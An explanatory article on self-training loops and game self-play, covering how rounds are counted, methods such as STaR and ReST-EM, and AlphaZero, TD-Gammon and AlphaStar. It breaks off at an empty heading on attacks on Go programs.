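# Self-play and iterated retraining: how many generations AI training loops have lasted

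## What a self-training loop is and how its generations are counted

In a self-training loop, a machine-learning model produces data, a selection rule keeps some of it, and training on that part yields the model's next version, which then produces new data. Programs that learn chess by playing themselves work this way, as do language models that practise on their own answers to mathematics problems. Each pass through the loop is a generation, or round. The number of rounds a loop can run before it stalls or gets worse has to be found by experiment, and the counts are hard to compare because experiments differ enormously in how much training they do per round.

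Self-training is about sixty years old. In its classical form, a program learns from a few examples that people have labelled, guesses the labels of many more, and then trains on its guesses (pseudo-labels) as well. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) cites Scudder (1965) and Yarowsky (1995) for this form.

### The parts of the loop

Two lines cover nearly every system of this kind:

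$$D_t = \mathrm{Select}(\mathrm{Generate}(\mathrm{model}_t))$$

$$\mathrm{model}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\mathrm{start},\, D_t)$$

Suppose a model is trained on math problems with known numerical answers. In round t, the Generate step uses model_t to produce several solutions to each problem. The Select step keeps the solutions whose final number matches the known answer, and these form the dataset D_t. The Train step trains a model on D_t, where "start" is the set of weights the model has when training begins. The result is model_(t+1), which generates the solutions for the next round.

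A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers (six billion in GPT-J, the model used in one early loop). Given the text so far, the weights determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model writes by drawing one token at a time at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can yield many different answers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, called gradient steps or updates, each of which uses a batch of examples to make the desired output slightly more probable.

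Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, usually questions paired with written answers. Reinforcement learning replaces the written answer with a score. The model writes an answer y to a question x, a reward r(x, y) rates it, and training raises the average reward over the answers that the model itself tends to give:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{model}(x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

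Reinforcement learning is nearly the same as fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ReST-EM that multiplies each answer's fine-tuning loss by its reward, so only the right answers affect training. ReST-EM differs from standard reinforcement learning mostly in when it draws answers. Standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing them from the latest weights, whereas ReST-EM draws a whole round's answers from one frozen model before training starts, which makes it possible to count the rounds.

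Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. A self-training loop is a chain of distillations in which the model from round t is the teacher and the model from round t+1 is the student. When both models have the same design, the process is called self-distillation.

Papers on self-training loops often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that gets every problem right one time in ten scores about 10% at pass@1 and above 99% at pass@64. A loop can therefore raise pass@1 a great deal by making rare right answers common, even if the model can't solve any new problems. Comparing scores at large k helps to distinguish this kind of gain from an ability to solve new problems.

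Loops differ most in the Select step. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of filters that keep an answer because its final result is correct, because it follows a written list of principles, because it agrees with the majority of the model's other attempts, or because the model itself rates it highly. An answer key used to check results is an outside signal, meaning information that the model did not produce. Majority votes and the model's own ratings add no outside information, and the survey warns that a model that judges its own answers may amplify its biases. A loop is closed if it receives no new data or judgements from outside after it starts.

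"Self-improvement" is a looser term. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require autonomy (no continuing human labelling or correction) and continuity (each round builds on earlier ones), but they allow teacher models and outside verifiers. By that definition, a loop that relies on an answer key counts as self-improvement, even though it is not closed.

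Select can also keep everything. Retraining on unfiltered output is the usual setting for model collapse, the progressive loss of quality or variety over generations, but even this kind of loop can help for a while. Wu and colleagues solved a small case exactly: linear regression, where the "model" is just a list of coefficients. The first fit uses noisy labels. Each later round draws fresh inputs X_t, labels them with the previous round's coefficients, and fits new coefficients to the result:

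$$Y_t = X_t\,\hat\beta_{t-1}$$

When a model has more coefficients than data points, every fit loses some of the signal. Let s be the variance of the inputs along the direction of the true signal (it is 1 in all other directions), and let τ be the ratio of coefficients to data points, minus one. After t rounds, a fraction (s/(s+τ))^(t+1) of the signal is left, while the error inherited from the noisy first labels shrinks by a factor of 1+τ in every round. If s = 25 and there are twice as many coefficients as data points, so that τ = 1, ten rounds cut the inherited error to about a thousandth and leave about 65% of the signal. Early rounds remove mostly noise and later rounds mostly signal, so the test error falls and then rises. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear model, so it can't tell us when to stop retraining a language model. It does show that a loop can have a best number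 of rounds even when it has no bugs.

### Continued and restarted training

The word "start" in the second formula hides a choice. In continued training each round begins from the weights that the last round produced. In restarted training each round begins from the same initial weights, and only the data carry over. (No school could arrange this for the pupil: every week she would wake with her memory of the first day of term and find a better folder on the desk.)

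In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J write out its reasoning on questions with known answers and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. They restarted from the original GPT-J for each round of fine-tuning "to avoid overfitting". Singh and colleagues also restarted each round, and compared this with continuing from the previous round's model. On APPS, the set of programming problems that supplied the training questions, the two methods did about equally well. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, restarting did substantially better, which suggests that continuing from round to round fits the model too closely to the training problems.

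When a loop restarts from the original model each round, the count of generations depends on what is being counted. The model from the thirtieth round is only one fine-tuning run away from the original, although the dataset has gone through thirty generations. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a single-author company preprint, describes an especially clear case. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, writes short programs in the language Lua and predicts four times what each will print. The Lua interpreter then runs each program to get the true output. Programs that the model got wrong at least once join a growing pool. Each round trains a new adapter (a small set of extra weights) on the whole pool, starting from the base model, so no trained weights carry over between rounds.

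There is only weak evidence that several rounds of such a loop achieve more than one round with a bigger batch of data. In Schröder's comparison, three rounds, ending with 2,100 programs in the pool, raised the average score on a fresh exam from 8.3% to 16.7%. A single training run on 2,100 programs proposed by the base model reached 14.6%, and the difference of 2.1 points is inconclusive under the statistical analysis fixed in advance. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, where the model scored 41.9% after three rounds and 40.3% after one round with three times as many sampled solutions. This evidence is also weak, because they suspected chance variation between fine-tuning runs elsewhere in the same experiments.

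Schröder separates three claims that people often conflate when they call a loop "recursive". A loop has a recursive structure if each round's model supplies the next round's data. It shows a benefit from recursion if it outperforms training on the same amount of data gathered without recursion. It shows accelerating improvement if better models are also better at improving models. The Lua experiment demonstrates only the recursive structure.

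### What one generation amounts to

The amount of training counted as one *generation* varies widely. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a loop with short generations, in which a task writer makes up questions and a solver answers them. Each cycle is five gradient steps for the task writer followed by ten for the solver. The two don't alternate at every step because a single update does not noticeably change what the solver can do. Singh and colleagues instead used a whole library of problems in each round. They drew 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, 240,000 in all, kept at most ten correct ones per problem, and fine-tuned until the score on held-out problems stopped rising. AI companies use "new generation" to mean an entire new model.

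*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go whose training is not divided into rounds. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, did train in rounds, because a new network took over only after beating the old one by a set margin. AlphaZero dropped that test and keeps one network, which plays with its latest weights while training continues. It went through 700,000 generations if each update counts as a generation, or one if each network does.

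Three separate counts avoid most of this confusion: rounds of new data, gradient updates, and separately trained models.

| Loop | Rounds of new data | Gradient updates | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, school mathematics | 36 | 40 in round 1, rising to a cap of 7,912 at round 30 | 36, each from the original weights |
| Singh and colleagues, MATH | 3 | until the held-out score stops rising | 3, each from the original weights |
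| *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* | 10 | 100 for the solver, 50 for the task writer | 2, both continued throughout |
| Schröder, Lua programs | 3 | 75, 225 and 525 | 12, because the three rounds ran under four random seeds |
| Silver and colleagues, chess | no separate rounds | 700,000 | 1 |

Round 30 of the school-mathematics loop alone took more than fifty times as many updates as all ten cycles of the task-writing loop. Batch sizes and step sizes also differ, so even that ratio is a rough comparison. Still, "ten iterations" in one paper and "three generations" in another don't use the same unit, so ranking loops by the numbers in their abstracts mostly reflects how each paper counts.

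The length of a run is also a poor guide to how long a loop can keep improving. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) observes that these systems, which include programs that revise their prompts or stored notes as well as their weights, usually run for a preset number of rounds or until the computing budget is gone. In its example, performance levels off after the first few rounds, but the run continues to round 40. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero, another loop with a task writer and a solver, for 15 rounds, and its accuracy peaked at round 4. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, report improvement through at least ten iterations, a lower bound because performance had not yet peaked. A useful record of a loop gives both the last round that improved performance and the last round that was run.

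### Supplying training data and doing research work

People use "recursive self-improvement" for two different activities. In the first, a self-training loop, the model's outputs become training data and so directly change the next version's weights. In the second, an AI system writes code, runs experiments or suggests designs for the people who build its successor, and none of its text has to enter the successor's training set. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the leading companies disagree about the phrase. Some apply it to any AI feedback on improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. The AI company Anthropic says its model Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, which is an example of the second activity. John Thickstun, a computer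 scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Schröder registered the Lua experiments under the label "RSI", for recursive self-improvement, but renamed them for publication because they test repeated self-training.

In practice, the two activities differ in how much computation their feedback takes. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), self-training methods rely on signals that take little computation, such as checking an answer or running code, whereas measuring one proposal for better language-model development takes a full training run. The paper's method avoids most of these runs by learning mainly from predicted gains, with a few real training runs to keep the predictions accurate. The two activities can also be combined, as when an AI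 agent sets up and runs a model's training.

Interest in the older loops comes from a forecast about AI doing research. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described to ABC News an AI that designs its next version, which designs the next, with the pace rising as AI takes over more of the work from slower humans. Self-training loops are an obvious place to look for evidence about how the pace changes over many generations, because they have been measured at each round. The comparison is loose, because in most of these loops people fixed the model's design, the training method and the test beforehand, and only the data and the weights changed from round to round. An AI that does research could change the design and the method too.

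## Game programs that learn by playing themselves

Some of the longest self-training runs have been in board games. A program can play against itself continuously, and the rules determine who won, so every game ends with an outside signal that takes almost no compute to obtain. The loop therefore isn't closed, even when it uses no human games.

### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel of IBM described an early loop of this kind in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of board features, such as the number of squares a side could move to. The sum used 16 features at a time, with 22 more in reserve. The program learned by changing the weights and replacing weak features with reserve ones.

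For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to get Alpha unstuck.

Alpha learned by comparing two scores: the one it had given the board at its previous move, and the one it got for the current board by looking ahead. If the second was higher, the first had probably been too pessimistic, so features that had counted in Alpha's favour gained weight and features that had counted against it lost weight. In effect, looking ahead trained the same scoring formula that the look-ahead relied on. Samuel noticed a hole in this scheme. A formula that merely counted the squares on the checkerboard would agree with itself perfectly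 and play terribly. He closed the hole with a fixed term for piece advantage that learning could not alter. (With the sign of that term reversed, he pointed out, the program would just get better and better at giving its pieces away.)

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play went from "extremely poor" to somewhat better than average. The weights were so unstable that Samuel slowed the changes and had Beta copy Alpha only after a majority of wins. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Beta now copied less often and a programming error disabled the copying for part of the series. Samuel expected progress to get harder as the play improved, and he believed his tests had already reached diminishing returns. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he traced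 the plateau to the list of features, which people had written and the program could not extend.

The program was much weaker than its fame suggested. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's best players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey had mostly beaten local players, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship.

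Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, got around the fixed list of features by using a neural network, which can form features of its own. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, had the network estimate the outcome of every position that a dice roll allowed, and the program then played the most promising move for whichever side was to move. After each move the weights w changed by

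$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here Y_t is the network's estimate of the outcome at move t, and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇_w Y_k is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at move k. If the estimate rises from one position to the next, the rule raises the earlier estimates. λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_(t+1). This final correction is the only one that uses an outside signal, since the others only make the estimates agree with each other.

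Tesauro first gave the network only the positions of the checkers. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units (internal nodes between input and output) played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games with the help of hand-built features. He then added those features to the self-play network to make TD-Gammon 1.0, which lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players. Version 2.0, which had much more training and a short search, lost seven points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. It had trained on 1.5 million games of self-play, according to Wikipedia's article *TD-Gammon*.

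TD-Gammon's average loss fell from about 0.25 points per game to 0.18 and then to 0.03. These figures show that the program was strong, but not how much each extra game of self-play improved it, because luck with the dice can easily swing a total over a few dozen games and Tesauro changed the search as well as the amount of training. The evidence that self-play discovered something new is stronger. For some thirty years, experts had played certain opening rolls by exposing a single checker on a valuable point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured moving one of the back checkers instead, and after a few players won tournaments that way, nearly everyone switched.

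Tesauro attributed part of TD-Gammon's success to the dice, because random rolls push self-play into positions that neither side would have chosen. In a game without chance, a program may keep returning to a narrow set of positions and settle on a poor strategy that happens to work against itself. He therefore suspected that self-play programs for chess and Go would need artificial noise, which AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later used.

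### One generation of AlphaGo Zero

The first versions of AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned largely from millions of human expert moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

The network reads a board position s and returns two outputs:

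$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The vector p holds a probability for each possible move. The number v is a forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights, written θ, are random in the first round, so p and v are meaningless at that point.

Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one path at a time. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, give 1,600 of these paths, called simulations, for each move. For every move a from a position s, the tree stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a) and the average forecast Q(s,a) of the positions found beyond that move. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest value of

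$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network considers likely, and it shrinks as a move collects visits, so neglected moves eventually get their turn. When the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the new forecast into Q for every move along the path.

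After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits gives a second set of probabilities, π. Suppose there are three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the search visits them 320, 1,120 and 160 times, then π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The first move, which the network rated highest, now ranks second because the positions that followed it looked worse than expected.

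The program uses the same network to play both sides, picking each move according to π until the game ends. The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for positions where the loser was. Every position becomes a training example with its π and z. In the two-line formula for self-training loops, the Select step here does not filter by quality, since the program learns from lost games as well as won ones. Instead, the search in the Generate step raises the quality of the data.

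Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which Silver and colleagues write for AlphaZero as

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If v was 0.1 in a position and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities, p, are from the search's, π. In the example with three moves it equals −(0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 1.14. It reaches its minimum of about 0.80 when p matches π, so training pushes the network to favor, without searching, the move that took 1,600 simulations to find.

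The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c (different from the c in the search). It discourages the very large weights a network might use to memorise individual games.

The trained network then guides the search in the next batch of games.

### The test for a new network

AlphaGo Zero generated its self-play games with the best network so far. After each round of training, the new network played a match against that one and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games. Samuel had used a similar test, updating Beta only after Alpha won a majority of games. The test is meant to keep a bad round of training from harming later ones, since a weaker network would produce weaker games for its successor to learn from.

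The test can also block small improvements. These programs' playing strength is measured on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss and a 55% score corresponds to a lead of roughly 35 points. Late in a run, when each round adds less than that, a new network would usually fail even if it was slightly better, and the old network would keep generating the games.

Without the test, AlphaZero can play with the latest weights instead of waiting for a round to finish. Silver and colleagues mention no other advantage, and they don't compare training with and without the test. They report that AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points, so dropping the test evidently did no great harm. How much it helped is unclear, because AlphaZero differed in other ways too. For example, it didn't rotate and reflect the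 board to turn each position into eight training examples, as AlphaGo Zero did, a method that works in Go but not in chess.

A single update changes the weights very little, which may be why the test proved unnecessary. If an update makes the network slightly worse, the search still corrects many of its moves, and training on the games that follow can undo the damage.

### Why the loop climbs

AlphaGo Zero improved through self-play because its search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it. Training the network on its own move probabilities would not have improved its choice of moves, because the cross-entropy is already at its minimum when the search probabilities π equal the network's probabilities p, so the weights would not change to favour different moves. After the 40-day run, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing the move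 it rated most probable without any search, had a rating of 3,055. Each round of training transfers some of the benefit of searching to the network, so the next search starts from better guesses.

A search that relies on the network's own forecasts can be more accurate than the network alone, partly because it combines many forecasts. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over a large part of the tree. Older chess programs instead work out the best line for both sides, which can carry the single worst error straight up to the move they choose. Samuel had made the related point that the further ahead a checkers program looks, the less the quality of its scoring formula matters.

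Some branches of the search also reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result and no forecast is needed. In the first rounds, such results are the only reliable information the program has. The network can learn from them to recognise positions that are nearly won. The search can then aim for those positions from further away, and reliable forecasts gradually spread back towards the opening. The results of complete games, which enter training as z, have the same effect. Without them, the forecasts could become consistent with each other but not with actual results, like those of Samuel's formula that counts squares.

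The same explanation applies to TD-Gammon, although its network trained without a deep search. The program searched one move ahead by trying every legal move and picking the position with the best forecast, and every game still ended in a real result. Deeper search gives each round of training a better target but requires far more computation per move.

This arrangement is called expert iteration, a name from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which appeared some months before AlphaGo Zero. The paper applies the method to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A fast neural network, called the apprentice, learns to imitate the moves chosen by a slow tree search, called the expert. The expert then uses the improved apprentice to guide its search. Silver and colleagues cite the work as an advance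 on the best Hex programs of the time.

The same idea can be used outside board games if there is a slow procedure that gives better answers than the model's first try, and a way to train the model on those answers. Iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly, follows this pattern. So do methods that have a language model attempt a problem many times and then train it on the attempts that a checker accepts.

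The search also has to try moves that the network rates poorly, or training would only reinforce the network's existing move choices. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, scaled to the typical number of legal moves in the game. This noise takes the place of the dice in backgammon, which Tesauro thought were very useful.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the game's rules to work out what a move leads to during the search and to score the finished game. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, searches using a network's learned model of how the game unfolds, and it matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It still relied on the real rules to score finished games.

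### How long the runs have lasted

DeepMind's main runs were short in calendar time and very large in the number of games.

| Run | Self-play games | Weight updates | Time | Strength at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 3 days | won 100–0 against the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 3.1 million | 40 days | stronger than AlphaGo Master |
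| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 700,000 | 9 hours | 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 700,000 | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 700,000 | 34 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Zero played itself in batches of 25,000 games, so it went through about 196 rounds of new data in its three-day run and about 1,160 in its 40-day run. Few training loops of any kind have come near 1,160 rounds. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 international titles, in 2016, and AlphaGo Master later beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs for chess and shogi.

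DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in two separate runs, one of three days and one of 40, although its statement that the program "became even stronger" after 40 days (DeepMind, 2017) sounds as if it describes a single run. The 40-day run started again from random weights and used a network of 40 blocks (groups of layers) instead of 20. Its higher rating therefore reflects a bigger network as well as six times as many games, and doesn't show how much the smaller network would have improved with another 37 days of training.

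AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a partly different order from human students. It found many of the standard corner sequences that people play, and later favored variations that people hadn't known. But it learned ladders, long chases across the board that beginners meet in their first lessons, only much later in training.

AlphaZero's chess training took only nine hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised processors to play the games and another 64, of a newer type, to train the network on them. Most of the computation goes into producing data, largely because every move in every game needs its own search of 800 simulations. The trained network lets AlphaZero search selectively. In its match against Stockfish, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move, so the score compares them only under those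 conditions.

AlphaZero's strength rose quickly and then slowly. In chess it passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 updates. In shogi it passed Elmo after 110,000, and in Go it passed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 165,000. More than half of the training in each game came after AlphaZero had passed these opponents. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong, but AlphaZero seems less suited to showing where such a method stops improving.

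Elo ratings are an imperfect measure of AlphaZero's progress. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many believe, a program can come close to perfection and still gain few points over a slightly weaker one. The ratings also come mainly from games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero, with a single outside program as an anchor. A gain therefore shows that the new version beats the old one, but not necessarily that it plays better against every opponent.

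The training schedule affects the curve too. DeepMind cut the step size three times during each run, ending at a thousandth of its starting value, and a network that takes tiny steps will improve slowly whether or not it has much left to learn. All three runs stopped at exactly 700,000 updates, which suggests the limit was chosen in advance. The runs therefore show that self-play can keep producing improvement for at least that long under those settings, but not that improvement had run out.

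Still, the improvement per game clearly shrinks as training continues. AlphaZero played more than four times as many games of Go as the three-day AlphaGo Zero and ended up about 70 Elo points ahead, although the differences between the two programs make this a rough comparison. A program that starts with random moves gains thousands of points early on by learning not to lose stones needlessly, which is more than it can gain from any later lesson.

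Longer runs have come from outside DeepMind. Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess are open-source programs that follow DeepMind's published methods and rely on volunteers' computers. Developers changed both programs during their runs. Leela Zero's developers moved to larger networks in stages, carrying the training over each time, and the network had reached 40 blocks by about 11 million games. Leela Chess Zero began in 2018, and its developers later replaced its original type of network with transformers, the design used in language models. A strength curve that spans such a change reflects the developers' work as well as the effect of the training loop.

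Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that the Go program KataGo reached a given strength with about a fiftieth of the computation that comparable methods needed. KataGo overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo, another copy of DeepMind's approach, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF had used thousands of them for two weeks. Much of the reduction came from changes that might carry over to other problems, and the rest came from techniques specific to Go.

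One of Wu's changes was to have KataGo's network predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board, as well as the best move and the winner. The program ignores these extra predictions when it plays, but training on them lets the network learn more from each finished game. Instead of a single result for a game of perhaps two hundred moves, the network also gets the owner of each of the board's 361 points. The rules of Go determine ownership as well as the winner, so this added information also comes from outside the network.

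KataGo's training then continued for much longer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the original run at the equivalent of 513 days on one V100 graphics processor, and the later networks at more than 15,000. That is about thirty times as much computation, though the increase is still smaller than Wu's fiftyfold saving. The later networks are stronger against other Go programs, so the loop had not reached its limit when KataGo overtook ELF. However, they still lost to opponents trained specifically to exploit their mistakes.

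## Where self-play in games goes wrong

A self-play program can beat its predecessor in every generation and still get no better. In the simplest case, rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first generation always plays rock and each later generation learns only to beat the one before it. The second generation plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. If each version's Elo rating came only from its match against the previous version, the ratings would climb without limit, even though the fourth generation is the same player as the first.

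A game is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive, and training in such a game can cycle, returning to earlier strategies. Cycling involves forgetting. For example, when a paper player is succeeded by a scissors player, training loses the ability to beat rock.

The usual fix is to train each generation against a mixture of all past versions, a method called fictitious play that dates from 1951. After the first rock, the best reply is paper, and paper is still best against an even mixture of rock and paper because it beats rock and draws with itself. Scissors becomes the better choice only when paper makes up more than two-thirds of the mixture. If the program keeps its current move when another is equally good, it plays one rock, three papers, six scissors and then nine rocks. The newest version still cycles through the three moves, but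 more and more slowly, and the mixture gradually approaches one-third of each, which no strategy can beat on average.

In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. This guarantee doesn't extend to the latest version on its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the newest version is always easy to beat, so developers have to keep the old versions or train a single network to play like the mixture.

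In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured forgetting in a simplified version of the video game StarCraft II. They recorded how often the current program beat the past version it did worst against, and averaged this over training. The average was 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for three methods that also used past opponents. Plain self-play still earned a high Elo rating against a fixed set of test opponents, so the rating alone would not have revealed the forgetting.

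### Why plain self-play can work in chess and Go

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved for hundreds of thousands of updates without a mixture of past opponents. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles counter one another. It narrows at both ends because there are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everybody.

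Their proof that the middle is enormous assigns each strategy a number, which the strategy encodes in its opening moves. Once both players know each other's numbers, they look up in a table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through every strategy in it. In Go, the players can each transmit about 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own half of the board while the result is still open, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible program would play like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that training will run into them.

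Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training with about 1,000 ready-made players for each of several games. They started with a population of weak players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but nearly all runs reached the strongest players once the population passed a size that depended on the game. A single opponent was enough in an artificial game with no cycles, but no population was large enough in another artificial game, the Disc game.

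On this account, a program that starts at a high level of skill needs fewer past opponents, and it can reach that level through either tree search or imitation of good human players. That fits AlphaZero, which searches before every move. The evidence for Go is thin, however, because the simulated players used a three-by-three board.

### StarCraft and Dota

StarCraft II is harder for self-play because two players build economies and armies in real time on a map they can see only in part, and many strategies have a specific counter. Vinyals and colleagues trained their program, AlphaStar, in a league of three kinds of agent. Main agents were meant to play people, main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The researchers periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a permanent opponent.

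A main agent played 35% of its training games against the current main agents and 50% against all the frozen players. The remaining 15% went to old main agents that it could no longer beat and to past main exploiters. If there were none of these, it played more games against the current main agents. Playing all past versions equally often would have wasted many games on opponents that the agent always beat, so AlphaStar usually chose a frozen opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

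$$(1 - \Pr[A \text{ beats } B])^p$$

where p is a positive constant. If p is 2, an opponent that A beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that A beats nine times in ten.

Professional player Dario Wünsch showed a journalist a match in which AlphaStar plugged a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals credited this habit to ordinary reinforcement learning but "especially" to the exploiters, which could attack through an imperfect wall.

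The league had 12 agents in training, ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. It relied heavily on human data, although DeepMind (2019) describes the process as fully automated. The agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, the program penalised them for straying from this imitation and sometimes rewarded them for following a build order taken from a human game. The human data helped because useful strategies can be almost impossible to find by chance. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, so training discourages it from building them. In the simplified setting, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Training without human data reached 149, below the 418 scored by the game's easiest built-in opponent.

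AlphaStar ended up rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% after imitation alone. Its training also showed little sign of cycling. When Vinyals and colleagues calculated the least exploitable mixture of league players at each point in training, recent players got most of the weight. The rating is weaker evidence that AlphaStar could resist a determined attacker, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents had no chance to study it.

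OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, used a simpler mixture. The latest version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20% (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The run lasted ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, but included only about 180 days of actual training because of restarts and returns to earlier versions.

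OpenAI Five's developers intervened much more than AlphaStar's did. They rewarded the system for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and they wrote fixed scripts for some decisions, such as the order in which characters bought items. They also limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters. The loop did not run unchanged for its ten months of training, because more than twenty times the developers changed the network, the training process or the version of the game and carried the old weights over, which they called surgery.

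OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 and then spent four days playing anyone who wanted a game. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though 3,140 of those wins came when opponents quit. Excluding those games, it won about 99.0%. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

### Attacks on Go programs

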